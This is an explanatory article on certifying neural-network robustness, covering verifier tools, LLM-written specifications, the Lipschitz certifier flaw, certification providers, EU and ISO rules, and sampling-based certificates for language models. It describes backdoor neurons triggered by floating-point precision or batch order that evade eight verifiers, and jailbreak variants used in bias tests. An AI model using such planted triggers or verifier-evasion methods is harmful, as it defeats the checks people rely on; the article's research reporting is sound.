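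In a short abstract, also titled *ConstraintFlow*, Singh justifies the language by pointing to general users of deep learning software, who may lack the background to develop a certifier. Most of them don't want to develop one, and the digit developer would still have to choose the radius, write the specifications and set the options. ConstraintFlow helps people who build verifiers, and their users benefit indirectly if new kinds of layers become verifiable sooner and with fewer mistakes. In 2024 users could not yet benefit, because the language had no compiler and the 13 checked lines could not replace the C program that certifies actual networks. The checker also couldn't handle curved steps such as the sigmoid function.

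### Tools for people who train networks

MathWorks offers the most conventional product, a single MATLAB function that runs α,β-CROWN. The user supplies the model file, the lower and upper limits of the inputs, the expected label and the options. The published example for the aircraft networks also includes the code that rescales the first and last layers and exports the result to ONNX. An engineer who already works in MATLAB avoids a separate installation and a second set of file formats. But the example includes no instructions for choosing the 17 options for another network.

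CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, focuses on the specification. Its language lets formulas refer to a network by name, as a function. The digit developer could load the network and a file of labelled images, set the radius once, and require in about a dozen lines that each image's label have the highest score under every permitted change. CAISAR translates this into queries for nine verification tools. Its formulas can also describe two networks at once, for instance requiring that a compressed network never differ from the original by more than 0.125.

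CAISAR can also include the rescaling in the specification. An engineer can then write property 1 with its limit of 1,500 on the score, instead of the 3.99 required on the verifier's own scale. CAISAR adds the conversion to the network as extra steps before it calls a verifier. In tests on one network for each of the ten aircraft properties, the conversion made verification much slower. The verifier PyRAT answered six of the ten queries in their usual form but only two with the conversion. Another verifier, nnenum, answered all ten in their usual form but crashed on three of the converted ones.

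The same tests produced contradictory answers. Marabou proved property 10, but its Python version reported a counterexample to the same query. With the conversion included, the Python version also reported counterexamples to three other properties that hold. Alberti and colleagues suspect a problem with floating-point arithmetic and reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. A user with only the Python version would have searched for a fault that the network did not have.

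Verifiers also don't always reach an answer on more expressive formulas. When Alberti and colleagues compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier ran out of time. For now, users choose the verifier themselves, although the team is working on a way to suggest one based on which tools succeeded on similar problems.

RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* helps at an earlier stage, by training networks that are easier to certify. It offers six training methods, including IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, through the same few commands. A 14-line program trains a network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and reports its clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Complete verification with α,β-CROWN requires an additional installation.

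CTRAIN can also search for training settings automatically, using the procedure from the 2026 reassessment of certified training. The published example sets some images aside for this search to avoid tuning on the test set. It then picks the network with the highest certified accuracy from the Pareto front. That network always has the lowest clean accuracy on the front, so a developer who copies the example without noticing this step unknowingly accepts the largest loss of clean accuracy to get the highest certified accuracy.

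### Requirements in plain English

Language models could take over the translation from a sentence to a specification. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, built a program that accepts requests such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("remove", one of nine that the program supports).
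2. A separate image model draws a box around the object in the photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the program returns "unknown".
4. The program writes a specification that lets the pixels inside the box change and keeps the others fixed.
5. An ordinary verifier checks the specification.

The language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of requests and the action in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder, and the best of four configurations drew the right box 55% of the time, the worst 23%. At least one of the four was right in 83% of cases, but someone then has to recognise which one. For a table of credit applications, where "age" is a column, the program found the right input every time.

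The approval step suits a user without formal training, because anybody can see whether a box surrounds a beak. But it does not catch every error in meaning. The request is that the bird "is classified correctly", while the generated specification requires that the class stay the same. The network in the experiment misclassifies about a quarter of the bird photographs, and for those a successful proof would show that hiding the beak does not change the wrong answer.

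Translation into general logic has similar problems. *VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) translates requirements into formulas, translates each formula back into English, and accepts it only if the result is similar enough to the original requirement. On 2,100 test problems, 94.46% of the formulas led to the correct answer about whether all the conditions could hold together, which leaves about 116 errors. A wrong formula can also give the right answer by luck, since there are only two possible answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models usually get the syntax of formal statements right but often get the meaning wrong. Asking the user to clarify helps, but errors persist when a requirement is new or ambiguous.

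A proof can succeed even if the translation is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) makes this point about specifications for C programs. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, so a tool that rewards specifications for passing may favour those that miss the fault. For the digit reader, the easiest specification to prove is one with a radius close to zero.

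A language model can also write the network itself. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 thirty plain-language descriptions of exact rules, such as check digits, calendars and routing tables, and had it write programs that set every weight without training. They proved that 25 of the 30 networks give the right answer on every permitted input. The other five compute taxes and were within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole dollar. The method works because each rule has a definite right answer that a program can calculate. No such rule exists for recognising a handwritten 7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule by itself.

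### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

ConstraintFlow checks whether a verifier's rules are correct in exact arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2^24 (16,777,216) gives 2^24, because the next number the format can represent is 2^24 + 2. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats.

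In 2020, Jia and Rinard used rounding to attack verified networks when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took a digit network trained for robustness at a radius of 0.1 and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The neuron's output reveals the computer's precision, and extra connections change the network's answers at the precision the attacker chose. One such network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

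Other versions were triggered by the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, a network classified 98.11% of the digits correctly when it received ten images at a time and 0.11% when it received one. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN. All eight detected the network triggered by the number of images. Four missed a version with a less obvious sum, and all eight missed both the precision trigger and the best-hidden order trigger. The best-hidden order trigger did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but it could in others.

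The verifiers correctly proved statements about the network as a mathematical function, but rounding made the computer run a slightly different function. In a network that nobody has tampered with, the difference is usually tiny and matters only when two scores are almost equal. A developer can guard against it by requiring the correct class's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. However, an attacker can plant a neuron that makes the difference as large as they want.

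A proof can cover the deployed arithmetic if its conditions are strict enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that when all the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions and no sum grows too large, 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors, whatever the order of the additions. Testing every permitted input is then a proof. Trained weights rarely have this form, and even for networks that qualify, common ways of speeding up a graphics processor void the guarantee. One of their networks, which measures distances in a maze, starts giving wrong answers at step 684 in 16-bit arithmetic.

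### The Lipschitz certifier and its replacement

The certified radius of a Lipschitz network comes out too large if it is calculated with too small a value of L, the limit on how fast the network's scores can change. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the program published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and found that attackers could exploit the program.

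One flaw was in the calculation of L. To estimate how much a layer can stretch a change, the program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights, each time dividing the result by its length to bring it back to length 1. It added 10^−9 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless when the weights are of ordinary size, but when they are very small, the added amount is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks in every round and the estimate of L shrinks with it.

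Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary digit-classification network. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true L essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test digits were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

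A second flaw was that the program certified the answer at any radius when all the classes had the same score, even though the slightest change to the input can alter the answer in a tie. The code was supposed to exclude only the winning class before looking for the strongest rival, but it excluded every class with the winning score. Rounding could also turn the L of a network with extremely small weights into zero, which made every answer appear robust at every radius.

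The method would have been unsafe even without these mistakes. Brau and colleagues explain that it approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early always gets an L that is too small. They add that LipNeXt, the network with up to two billion weights, trains at reduced precision to save time, so its L depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

The replacement by Tobler and colleagues approaches L from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never less than the true stretch. It then multiplies the table of weights by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped), calculates the same quantity for the result, and takes a root to undo the multiplication. Repeating this step gives tighter upper bounds. In the two-input classifier from the first section, the first layer stretches a change by a factor of at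 most √2, or about 1.414, and the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48. The program can stop at any of them and the certificate will still be valid, but its radius will be smaller than necessary.

They wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code does what its specification says. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no uncontrolled rounding. For an ordinary digit network with eight hidden layers, it needed 17 minutes to calculate L and then about 8 milliseconds per answer. It certified 95.74% of the test digits at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% that the flawed program certified on the same network.

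The digit developer should not read 0.3 as stronger than the 0.1 chosen at the start, because 0.3 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while 0.1 limits the change to each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a Euclidean length of 2.8.

The verified program handles only simple ReLU networks without added constants. For CIFAR-10 it took 19 hours, and the network was both correct and certified on 35.95% of the images at a radius of 0.141. Unverified programs reach 78.1% with more advanced networks. The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts, and it describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which the deployed network does not. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this difference in arithmetic.

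### What a user can check

A developer who cannot follow a proof can still check a counterexample by running the deployed network on it. This check would have resolved the conflicting results from the two versions of Marabou in seconds.

Certificates are harder to confirm, but the developer can try to refute them by attacking the deployed network within the certified radius. A single successful attack proves that something is wrong with the tool, the specification or the deployment. Such attacks would have exposed the Lipschitz certifier's inflated radii almost immediately, but they would probably have missed the false proofs on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid the counterexamples from ordinary attacks. A second verifier can catch some of the remaining errors, but not those that both verifiers share, such as the errors common to all eight verifiers in the tests by Szász and colleagues.

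Developers who trained their own network have little reason to fear a planted neuron. For a downloaded network, it makes sense to repeat the ordinary accuracy test with the exact hardware, precision and batch size that the product will use. A fall from 98.11% to 0.11% would be obvious and would reveal a problem that the verifiers missed. But an attacker could avoid detection by changing the answers for only a few inputs. A later software update could also change the order of additions and set off a trigger that was inactive during the test.

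## Safe Intelligence and other providers of certification

A developer who does not want to write specifications or choose a verifier's options could pay a specialist to do it. Safe Intelligence, a spinout from Imperial College London, sells something close to this service. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of safe AI at Imperial, founded it in 2021. In February 2025, UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* reported that the company had raised £4.15 million from investors led by Amadeus Capital Partners.

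### Proofs for images and tables

Safe Intelligence's tools work on neural networks and decision trees that process images or tabular data. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the tools can verify a model and help make it more robust, and early customers in finance, transport, robotics and aviation also get hands-on support. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an article on Imperial's website, Silverman mentions models for lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft.

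A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant earns more than £30,000, so each of its outputs applies to a box-shaped region of inputs. To prove that a pay rise never turns an approval into a refusal, a verifier can compare the boxes in pairs. Lenders often add up the scores of hundreds of trees, and the number of combinations to check then grows quickly, as it does with ReLU neurons.

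Silverman also writes that the platform can test an autopilot against the full range of lighting changes that a sunset could cause. Proving such a claim would first require a formula for how a sunset changes each pixel. Two recent papers that Lomuscio co-wrote deal with changes that are easier to describe.

One of them, by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, is about cameras that move. Two of the researchers work for Safe Intelligence and two for the aircraft maker Joby Aviation. They considered flat scenes such as road signs and runways, where geometry gives an exact formula for how each pixel changes as the camera turns or shifts. For a turning camera, their method works as follows:

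1. Calculate a pixel's value at a sample of camera angles.
2. Fit straight lines below and above those values.
3. Use the formula to limit how fast the value can change with the angle, and move the lines outwards until the value cannot cross them between samples.
4. Repeat this for every pixel and give all the lines to a complete verifier.

For a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, the verifier certified only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. On handwritten digits, it certified 76% of images for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees and none at 10 degrees.

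Some of the uncertified images may well be robust. The lines also allow images that no camera position would produce, and a proof has to cover those too. Nobody had trained the runway network for robustness, and such networks are hard to certify even for tiny pixel changes. But an engineer who needs to know how much the camera can shake would get almost no assurance from these proofs.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, a method that gives up some certainty to handle much larger networks. It works on ImageNet classifiers as large as ResNet-152 and on vision transformers. Safe Intelligence reports using it on models with up to 300 million adjustable parameters.

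H²V relies on a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the image rotates, shifts or changes size. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points at both 0 and 10 degrees of rotation. If the lead can change by at most 0.3 points per degree, it never falls below 0.5 in between, so the predicted class does not change. If the lead can change by 0.5 points per degree, it could reach zero after 4 degrees.

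H²V searches several kinds of change at once by following a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through every combination of settings. The score can change faster along this line, so the search needs more points. With four settings (rotation, size and two directions of shift), halving the uncertainty between evenly spaced points takes 16 times as many points.

H²V's main weakness is that it estimates the limit on the rate of change and refines the estimate as it runs. An estimate that is too low can lead to a false proof, as it did in the flawed Lipschitz certifier. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is sound. Outside those conditions, they found no wrong results on a large set of problems from VNN-COMP and SoundnessBench. This is encouraging because SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples, but it is still evidence from testing. A customer who hears that a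 model is "verified" therefore needs to ask which method the provider used and whether its conditions held.

### Spec27 and the return to testing

When Safe Intelligence announced its funding, Startups Magazine reported that some of its techniques would later apply to language models. In 2026 the company released Spec27, which tests AI applications from the outside. Chief executive Willmott wrote in the launch post, *Spec27*, that the methods developed for images and tables "don't translate well" to language models, even in tightly constrained uses. The models and their possible inputs are too numerous to cover, and a tester often cannot get access to the model itself.

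Spec27 still starts from a specification, but a much looser one than a pair of formal conditions. Willmott (2026), in *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, describes what it might contain for a customer-service chatbot:

- examples of good answers
- business rules, such as no discount above 10% and no refund after 30 days
- a list of relevant terms, such as the destinations an airline serves
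- terms that must not replace each other, such as "gross profit" and "gross sales"
- the rights of different users
- the amount of variation, such as typing errors, that the chatbot must tolerate.

The program generates variants of the test questions and sends them to the application. It measures similarity in meaning to keep each variant close to the original. Users can also select adversarial methods, which search through similar wordings of a question for one that causes a failure.

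Willmott acknowledges that it is "pretty hard" to test that a rule is never broken. If 10,000 variants produce no forbidden discount, the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 from the first section does not apply. That limit holds only for independent samples from real use, and Spec27 chooses its variants deliberately. A deliberate search is more likely than random sampling to find a fault, but finding none does not establish a failure rate. For a rule this clear, a shop could make its ordering software reject any discount above 10%. The chatbot might still promise a customer 15%, which Spec27 could catch.

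### The backdoor certification prototype

According to NSF, the prototype it funded from April 2022 to June 2023 was also both a certification service and a "detector" of backdoors. The detection method needed no training data or examples of tampered networks, so a customer could have submitted the network alone. The developers also planned to cover time series, documents and three-dimensional scans. NSF lists the project as closed and reports no results.

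A detector that finds nothing may have missed the backdoor. To prove that there is none, a verifier would need a specification such as "no pattern of up to 20 pixels, added to these 1,000 photographs, makes the network label more than half of them as stop signs". It would have to check the effect of every such pattern on all 1,000 photographs together, which is much harder than proving local robustness around one photograph at a time. The proof would still not cover larger patterns or other kinds of trigger.

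### Two meanings of "certificate"

TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, issues a different kind of certificate. Its Trusted AI scheme covers applications based on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Inspectors check the list of requirements, read documents, interview staff and examine the model and its protection against manipulation. They use 56 categories: 21 for security, 12 for the data, model and documentation, 9 for ethics and 14 for data protection. An application that passes receives a certificate, followed by annual audits and recertification after three years.

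TÜV AUSTRIA says the certificate confirms an application's robustness, safety and suitability for defined uses. That claim is much broader than any in the earlier sections, and it rests partly on the inspectors' judgement. The published outline of the procedure includes no formal proof. A mathematical certificate covers only one set of weights and one specification. It has no expiry date, but it no longer applies to the product once its weights change.

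A proof can nevertheless be part of an inspection. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a Swiss scheme, developed with the certification company CertX, that divides trustworthiness into 139 objectives. Each objective has a list of "means of compliance", the ways an applicant can show that it meets the objective. These concern the development process, the documentation or the technical methods, 95 of which Forster and colleagues evaluated for this purpose.

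Suppose an aircraft manufacturer had to show that its runway detector tolerates camera vibration. Proofs for rotations of up to 1 degree around 1,000 test images could be the technical evidence. The manufacturer would also have to document flight measurements showing that vibration stays below 1 degree, and set up a process that repeats the proofs whenever it retrains the network. The verifier cannot determine whether the verified network is the one in the aircraft, whether the images represent real approaches, or whether the share of images with a proof is high enough, so an inspector would check these points.

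### Three ways to organise a service

What a provider can prove depends largely on what the client gives it.

| The client provides | What the provider can establish | What the client reveals | Who chooses the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Sound proofs and counterexamples, with some cases left unknown | The whole model | The client, usually with the provider's help |
| Query access | Counterexamples, estimated failure rates, or probabilistic certificates for a smoothed classifier | The model's answers | The client, or a buyer who wants to test a supplier's system |
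| Data for training a new model | Sound proofs, usually for a larger share of inputs | The training data and the intended use | The client, but the provider also influences the balance between accuracy and provability |

A client can avoid revealing its weights by running the provider's verifier on its own computers. It would still need help with the specification. A provider that earns money from successful certificates has a reason to suggest a specification that is easy to prove, such as one with a tiny perturbation radius. The client should therefore set the radius from measurements of its own cameras or sensors before anyone runs the verifier.

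A provider that can only query a network cannot prove a claim about infinitely many inputs from a finite number of answers unless it assumes something about the network, because another network could give the same answers and fail on the next input. *GeoRobust*, the method in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), searches for the most harmful geometric change by dividing up the possible settings and querying the network at the centre of each part. Its convergence guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change, although the method does not need to know the limit. Without a known limit, a client cannot tell how close the search was to the worst case when it stopped. Randomized smoothing avoids this assumption by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

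Letting the provider train the model can greatly increase the number of successful proofs, as happened with De Palma's teacher and student networks, but the client has to hand over training data, which may include medical or financial records. The provider could also sacrifice too much clean accuracy to raise certified accuracy, so a contract should set a minimum for both. The client should withhold a test set from the provider, because otherwise the provider would be evaluating a model it had tuned itself.

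### Proofs that the client can check

A client can confirm a counterexample by running its network once, but it can check a proof only if the provider's verifier records how it reached its answer.

The proof for the earlier two-neuron network would need only a short record. The record splits the inputs by whether s, the first neuron's input, is positive or negative. For the negative case, it also gives the upper line r2 ≤ 0.5s + 0.1 and β = 0.5. A checking program confirms that the two cases cover every input, that the line lies above the neuron's output and that β is not negative. It then repeats the final calculation and finds that y is at least 0.05 in both cases. If a bug had made the verifier record β = 0.1, the checker would get a lower limit of −0.03 and reject the proof.

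The checker does not have to search for the split or for β, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect. Somebody could also prove the checker correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their Lipschitz program, and have it use exact fractions to avoid rounding. The client would then not have to trust the provider's software or its honesty about whether the specification holds. The client would still have to judge whether the specification is the right one and whether the deployed network rounds its results differently.

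Records for realistic networks would be much longer. The record for one of Reluplex's proofs of the first aircraft property would contain about 37,000 cases, each with its own numbers. In a deep network, the limits on the inner neurons need justification too. The checker also needs the weights, so a buyer or inspector who is not allowed to see them could not run it.

Clients can check certificates based on sampling in a weaker sense. A dishonest provider could run the sampling many times and report the most favourable result, but a client can repeat the sampling with its own random numbers.

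Checkable proofs are still mostly a research goal for neural networks. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its *funded projects* include work on a common language for specifications and a platform that checks proof certificates.

### What law and standards require in late 2026

Neither the EU AI Act, the ISO/IEC standards on neural network robustness, nor the main aviation guidance requires developers to supply a formal proof.

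The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the AI Act, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit assessment or recruitment, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup systems. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples.

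A local robustness proof could be good evidence on that last point but much less useful for the other duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that robustness also concerns changes in the source of the data, such as a new X-ray machine. A new machine could change an image by far more than the radius of any certificate described so far.

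These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. According to the National Law Review, the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a date of 2 August 2028. It also reports that several of the European standards went out for public consultation in spring 2026, while others were in the final stages of approval. These standards could still require more specific evidence than the Act does.

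Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements, including those in Article 15. The Act also distinguishes ordinary updates from a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A mathematical certificate, by contrast, does not carry over to a network that has had even a small update.

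The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more explicit about proof, but it is voluntary. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers only formal methods. It distinguishes demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, from proving it, which requires formal analysis. It also explains how to define the system and the requirement and how to apply a suitable method. A separate part on statistical methods was still a draft in 2026, though ISO/IEC members had finished voting on it.

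Part 2 also asks users to describe the inputs through measurable attributes. In its face recognition example, the minimum size is 40×40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. Software can easily check the size of an image region, but visibility is much harder to turn into a specification because no simple limit on pixel values captures how much of a face is hidden.

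Aviation has separate rules. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products such as unmanned aircraft, and Article 15 is not one of them. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. Both are non-binding guidance. Durand and colleagues followed these recommendations by choosing a low-risk use for their experiment, a network that only informs the pilot's decision to continue an approach. Even for this use, formal verification could not have been the main evidence that the network was safe, because it produced proofs for only 1% of images under a 1-degree rotation.

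## Language models and certificates based on samples of prompts

Safe Intelligence went back to testing when it began working on language models. A large language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can still calculate guarantees for such models, but most concern the average over a random sample of prompts, and the strictest cover a single prompt.

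### Why exact verification does not carry over

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, about 500 times as many as VGG-16, the largest image classifier in VNN-COMP. Language models are hard to verify because of their size and because they contain attention layers, which made vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights hard to verify in the same competition.

Text also has no natural equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Replacing "now" with "not" changes only one letter but can reverse an instruction. A verifier could instead vary the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but most of the resulting values don't correspond to any text. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) dismiss earlier specifications of small changes, such as swapping words from a fixed list, as toy examples.

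A classifier gives one answer, whereas a language model usually draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible 32-token answers. The standard final step in computing the probabilities makes every one greater than zero, so in exact arithmetic any harmful text within the length limit has some chance of appearing. Unless something outside the model blocks such text, the claim that the model never produces it is therefore false. A useful specification has to limit the probability of harmful text instead.

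Many of the most capable models are closed, so customers can send prompts but cannot see the weights. Nobody has a formula for "harmless", either. A rule can forbid particular words, but for most requirements a person or another model has to judge the answers.

The largest language model with a published proof of any formal property appears to be Llama-3.3-70B. BEAVER, a program described below, produced the proofs, each of which concerns the possible answers to a single prompt. Anyone with access to a larger model's probabilities could run BEAVER on it, so the method is not limited to 70 billion weights. Transformers that can be proved to meet a specification covering a whole set of inputs, as in the earlier sections, are smaller by a factor of almost a million.

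### Sampling from a stated set of prompts

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois ask how likely a language model is to give a good answer when a program draws the prompt at random from a very large set. They gave up on proofs about every prompt. An early version of their paper *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls checking fairness on all inputs "futile", because attackers will always find a few prompts that produce a biased answer. The researchers also rejected randomized smoothing, because its guarantee covers only the smoothed model, which takes far more computation to run.

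Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, applied this idea to questions about a supplied text. They built the questions from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "drug A treats disease B". One graph, PrimeKG, covers precision medicine and has over 100,000 entries and four million links. The other, Wikidata5m, covers general knowledge. A certificate takes the following steps:

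1. Fix a starting entry, such as "paracetamol overdose", and draw a random chain of linked facts from it.
2. Turn the chain into a multiple-choice question, choosing at random among synonyms for each name.
3. Add the texts that contain the facts. In the harder version, shuffle them and add a distractor, a text about a related entry that leads to a wrong answer.
4. Send the prompt to the model and compare its choice with the graph.
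5. Repeat this for 250 prompts and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence.

If a model answers 175 of the 250 questions correctly, the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. This interval bounds the probability that the model will correctly answer the next question from the same generator. The generator could produce far more questions than anybody could list. Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes.

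The study covers models from 2024, which newer ones have since overtaken. The table gives the lower and upper limits, averaged over all certificates for each graph. It also gives each model's score on a fixed set of questions that used one name per entry and no distractors. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Wikidata5m: fixed set | Without distractors | With distractors | PrimeKG: fixed set | Without distractors | With distractors |
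|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87 | 80–89 | 64–75 | 100 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 80–89 | 62–74 | 99 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion weights) | 63 | 54–66 | 33–45 | 98 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
| Llama (11 billion) | 61 | 50–63 | 33–45 | 97 | 91–97 | 84–92 |
| Llama (1 billion) | 38 | 30–41 | 22–33 | 48 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

Distractors lowered every model's score and changed a ranking. Phi-3 scored one point higher than the 11-billion-weight Llama on the fixed medical questions, but Llama scored higher with distractors.

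Chaudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary benchmarks inflate performance. The table only partly supports that claim. Without distractors, every fixed score lies inside the corresponding interval or at its upper end. The large drop appears when distractors make the questions harder, and a fixed set of questions with distractors would probably have shown it too. Choosing a harder and more realistic source of questions mattered more here than adding a guarantee.

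At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 can be wrong, so on average up to 2.5 of the 50 certificates for Wikidata5m could miss the true value. For the overall average, however, the intervals are much wider than necessary. The 50 certificates together contain 12,500 answers, enough to determine that average to within about one percentage point.

### What the interval certifies

Such an interval is a certificate under the definition from the first section, because it states that a specification holds with a given probability. It is also a finite test with an error bar. The same formula would apply to any benchmark whose questions were drawn at random from a stated source. Most benchmarks have no such source, so nobody can say which larger set of questions their scores describe. Chaudhary's method avoids this problem because the program that generates the prompts defines the set exactly.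 Using new questions for each test also makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising the answers.

Such a certificate still does not show that the model is safe on every input. Suppose the generator can produce a million prompts with equal probability and the model fails on 1,000 of them. There is a 78% chance that 250 random prompts include none of the failures, in which case the certificate would correctly put the probability of a good answer at 98.5% or more. But an attacker who found one of the 1,000 failing prompts could use it as often as they liked.

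Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that their specifications describe average behaviour, not the worst case. They sent models pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race, with the same random prefix in front of both. Some prefixes were variations on a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safety training.

With the unmodified jailbreak, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time on one set of prompts. With random variations of the jailbreak, the average interval for that rate was 80–96%. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison of question sets, because the random prompts were derived from the original, yet testing only the original missed the problem. The variations did not always make the jailbreak stronger. On another set of prompts, GPT-3.5 gave unbiased answers 57% of the time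 with the original and 66–88% with the variations.

An interval can only be as good as the judge that labels the answers. The program that detected gender bias in this study agreed with people in 76% of cases. If it disagreed with them on the other 24% of the answers behind a certificate, a lower limit of 93% based on its labels could correspond to as little as 69% based on human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to allow for a judge's errors. It warns that any biases in the human labels carry over into the certificate, and that nobody should rely on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

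The choice of question matters as much as the choice of judge. Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for describing sets of prompts, and used it to test models that interpret images from a driving simulator. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL was right 78–88% of the time in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. The road was always clear, so a model that said "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, and the wrong answer was to rule out a turn that was possible. When asked whether the vehicle needed to stop, the same model did better in rain (79–90%) than in clear weather (49–61%). Chaudhary and colleagues call the right-turn result in rain a critical safety failure, but the model may simply have become more cautious.

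They justify calling the results certificates mostly on practical grounds. The method works on closed models of any size or design, and the user can choose the set of prompts to match the application. Overlapping intervals also discourage people from ranking models on differences that may be due to chance. They describe such guarantees as the strongest attainable for real deployments. That may well be right for closed models, but stronger guarantees already exist for open ones. A provider can also void a closed model's certificate by replacing the model behind the same name.

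### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token before it draws one. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use these probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of the answer, and the probabilities of different answers can be added up. BEAVER works as follows:

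1. Take the most likely answer, finished or unfinished, that remains undecided.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every continuation.
3. If it is finished, check it against the requirement and add its probability to the total for acceptable or unacceptable answers.
4. Repeat until every undecided answer has a probability below a chosen limit, or until the budget runs out.

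In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a directory. The requirement forbids any answer that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. The model starts its answer with `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12 and `chmod` with 0.05, and other options share the rest. After eight runs, BEAVER has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and an unacceptable one with 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91.

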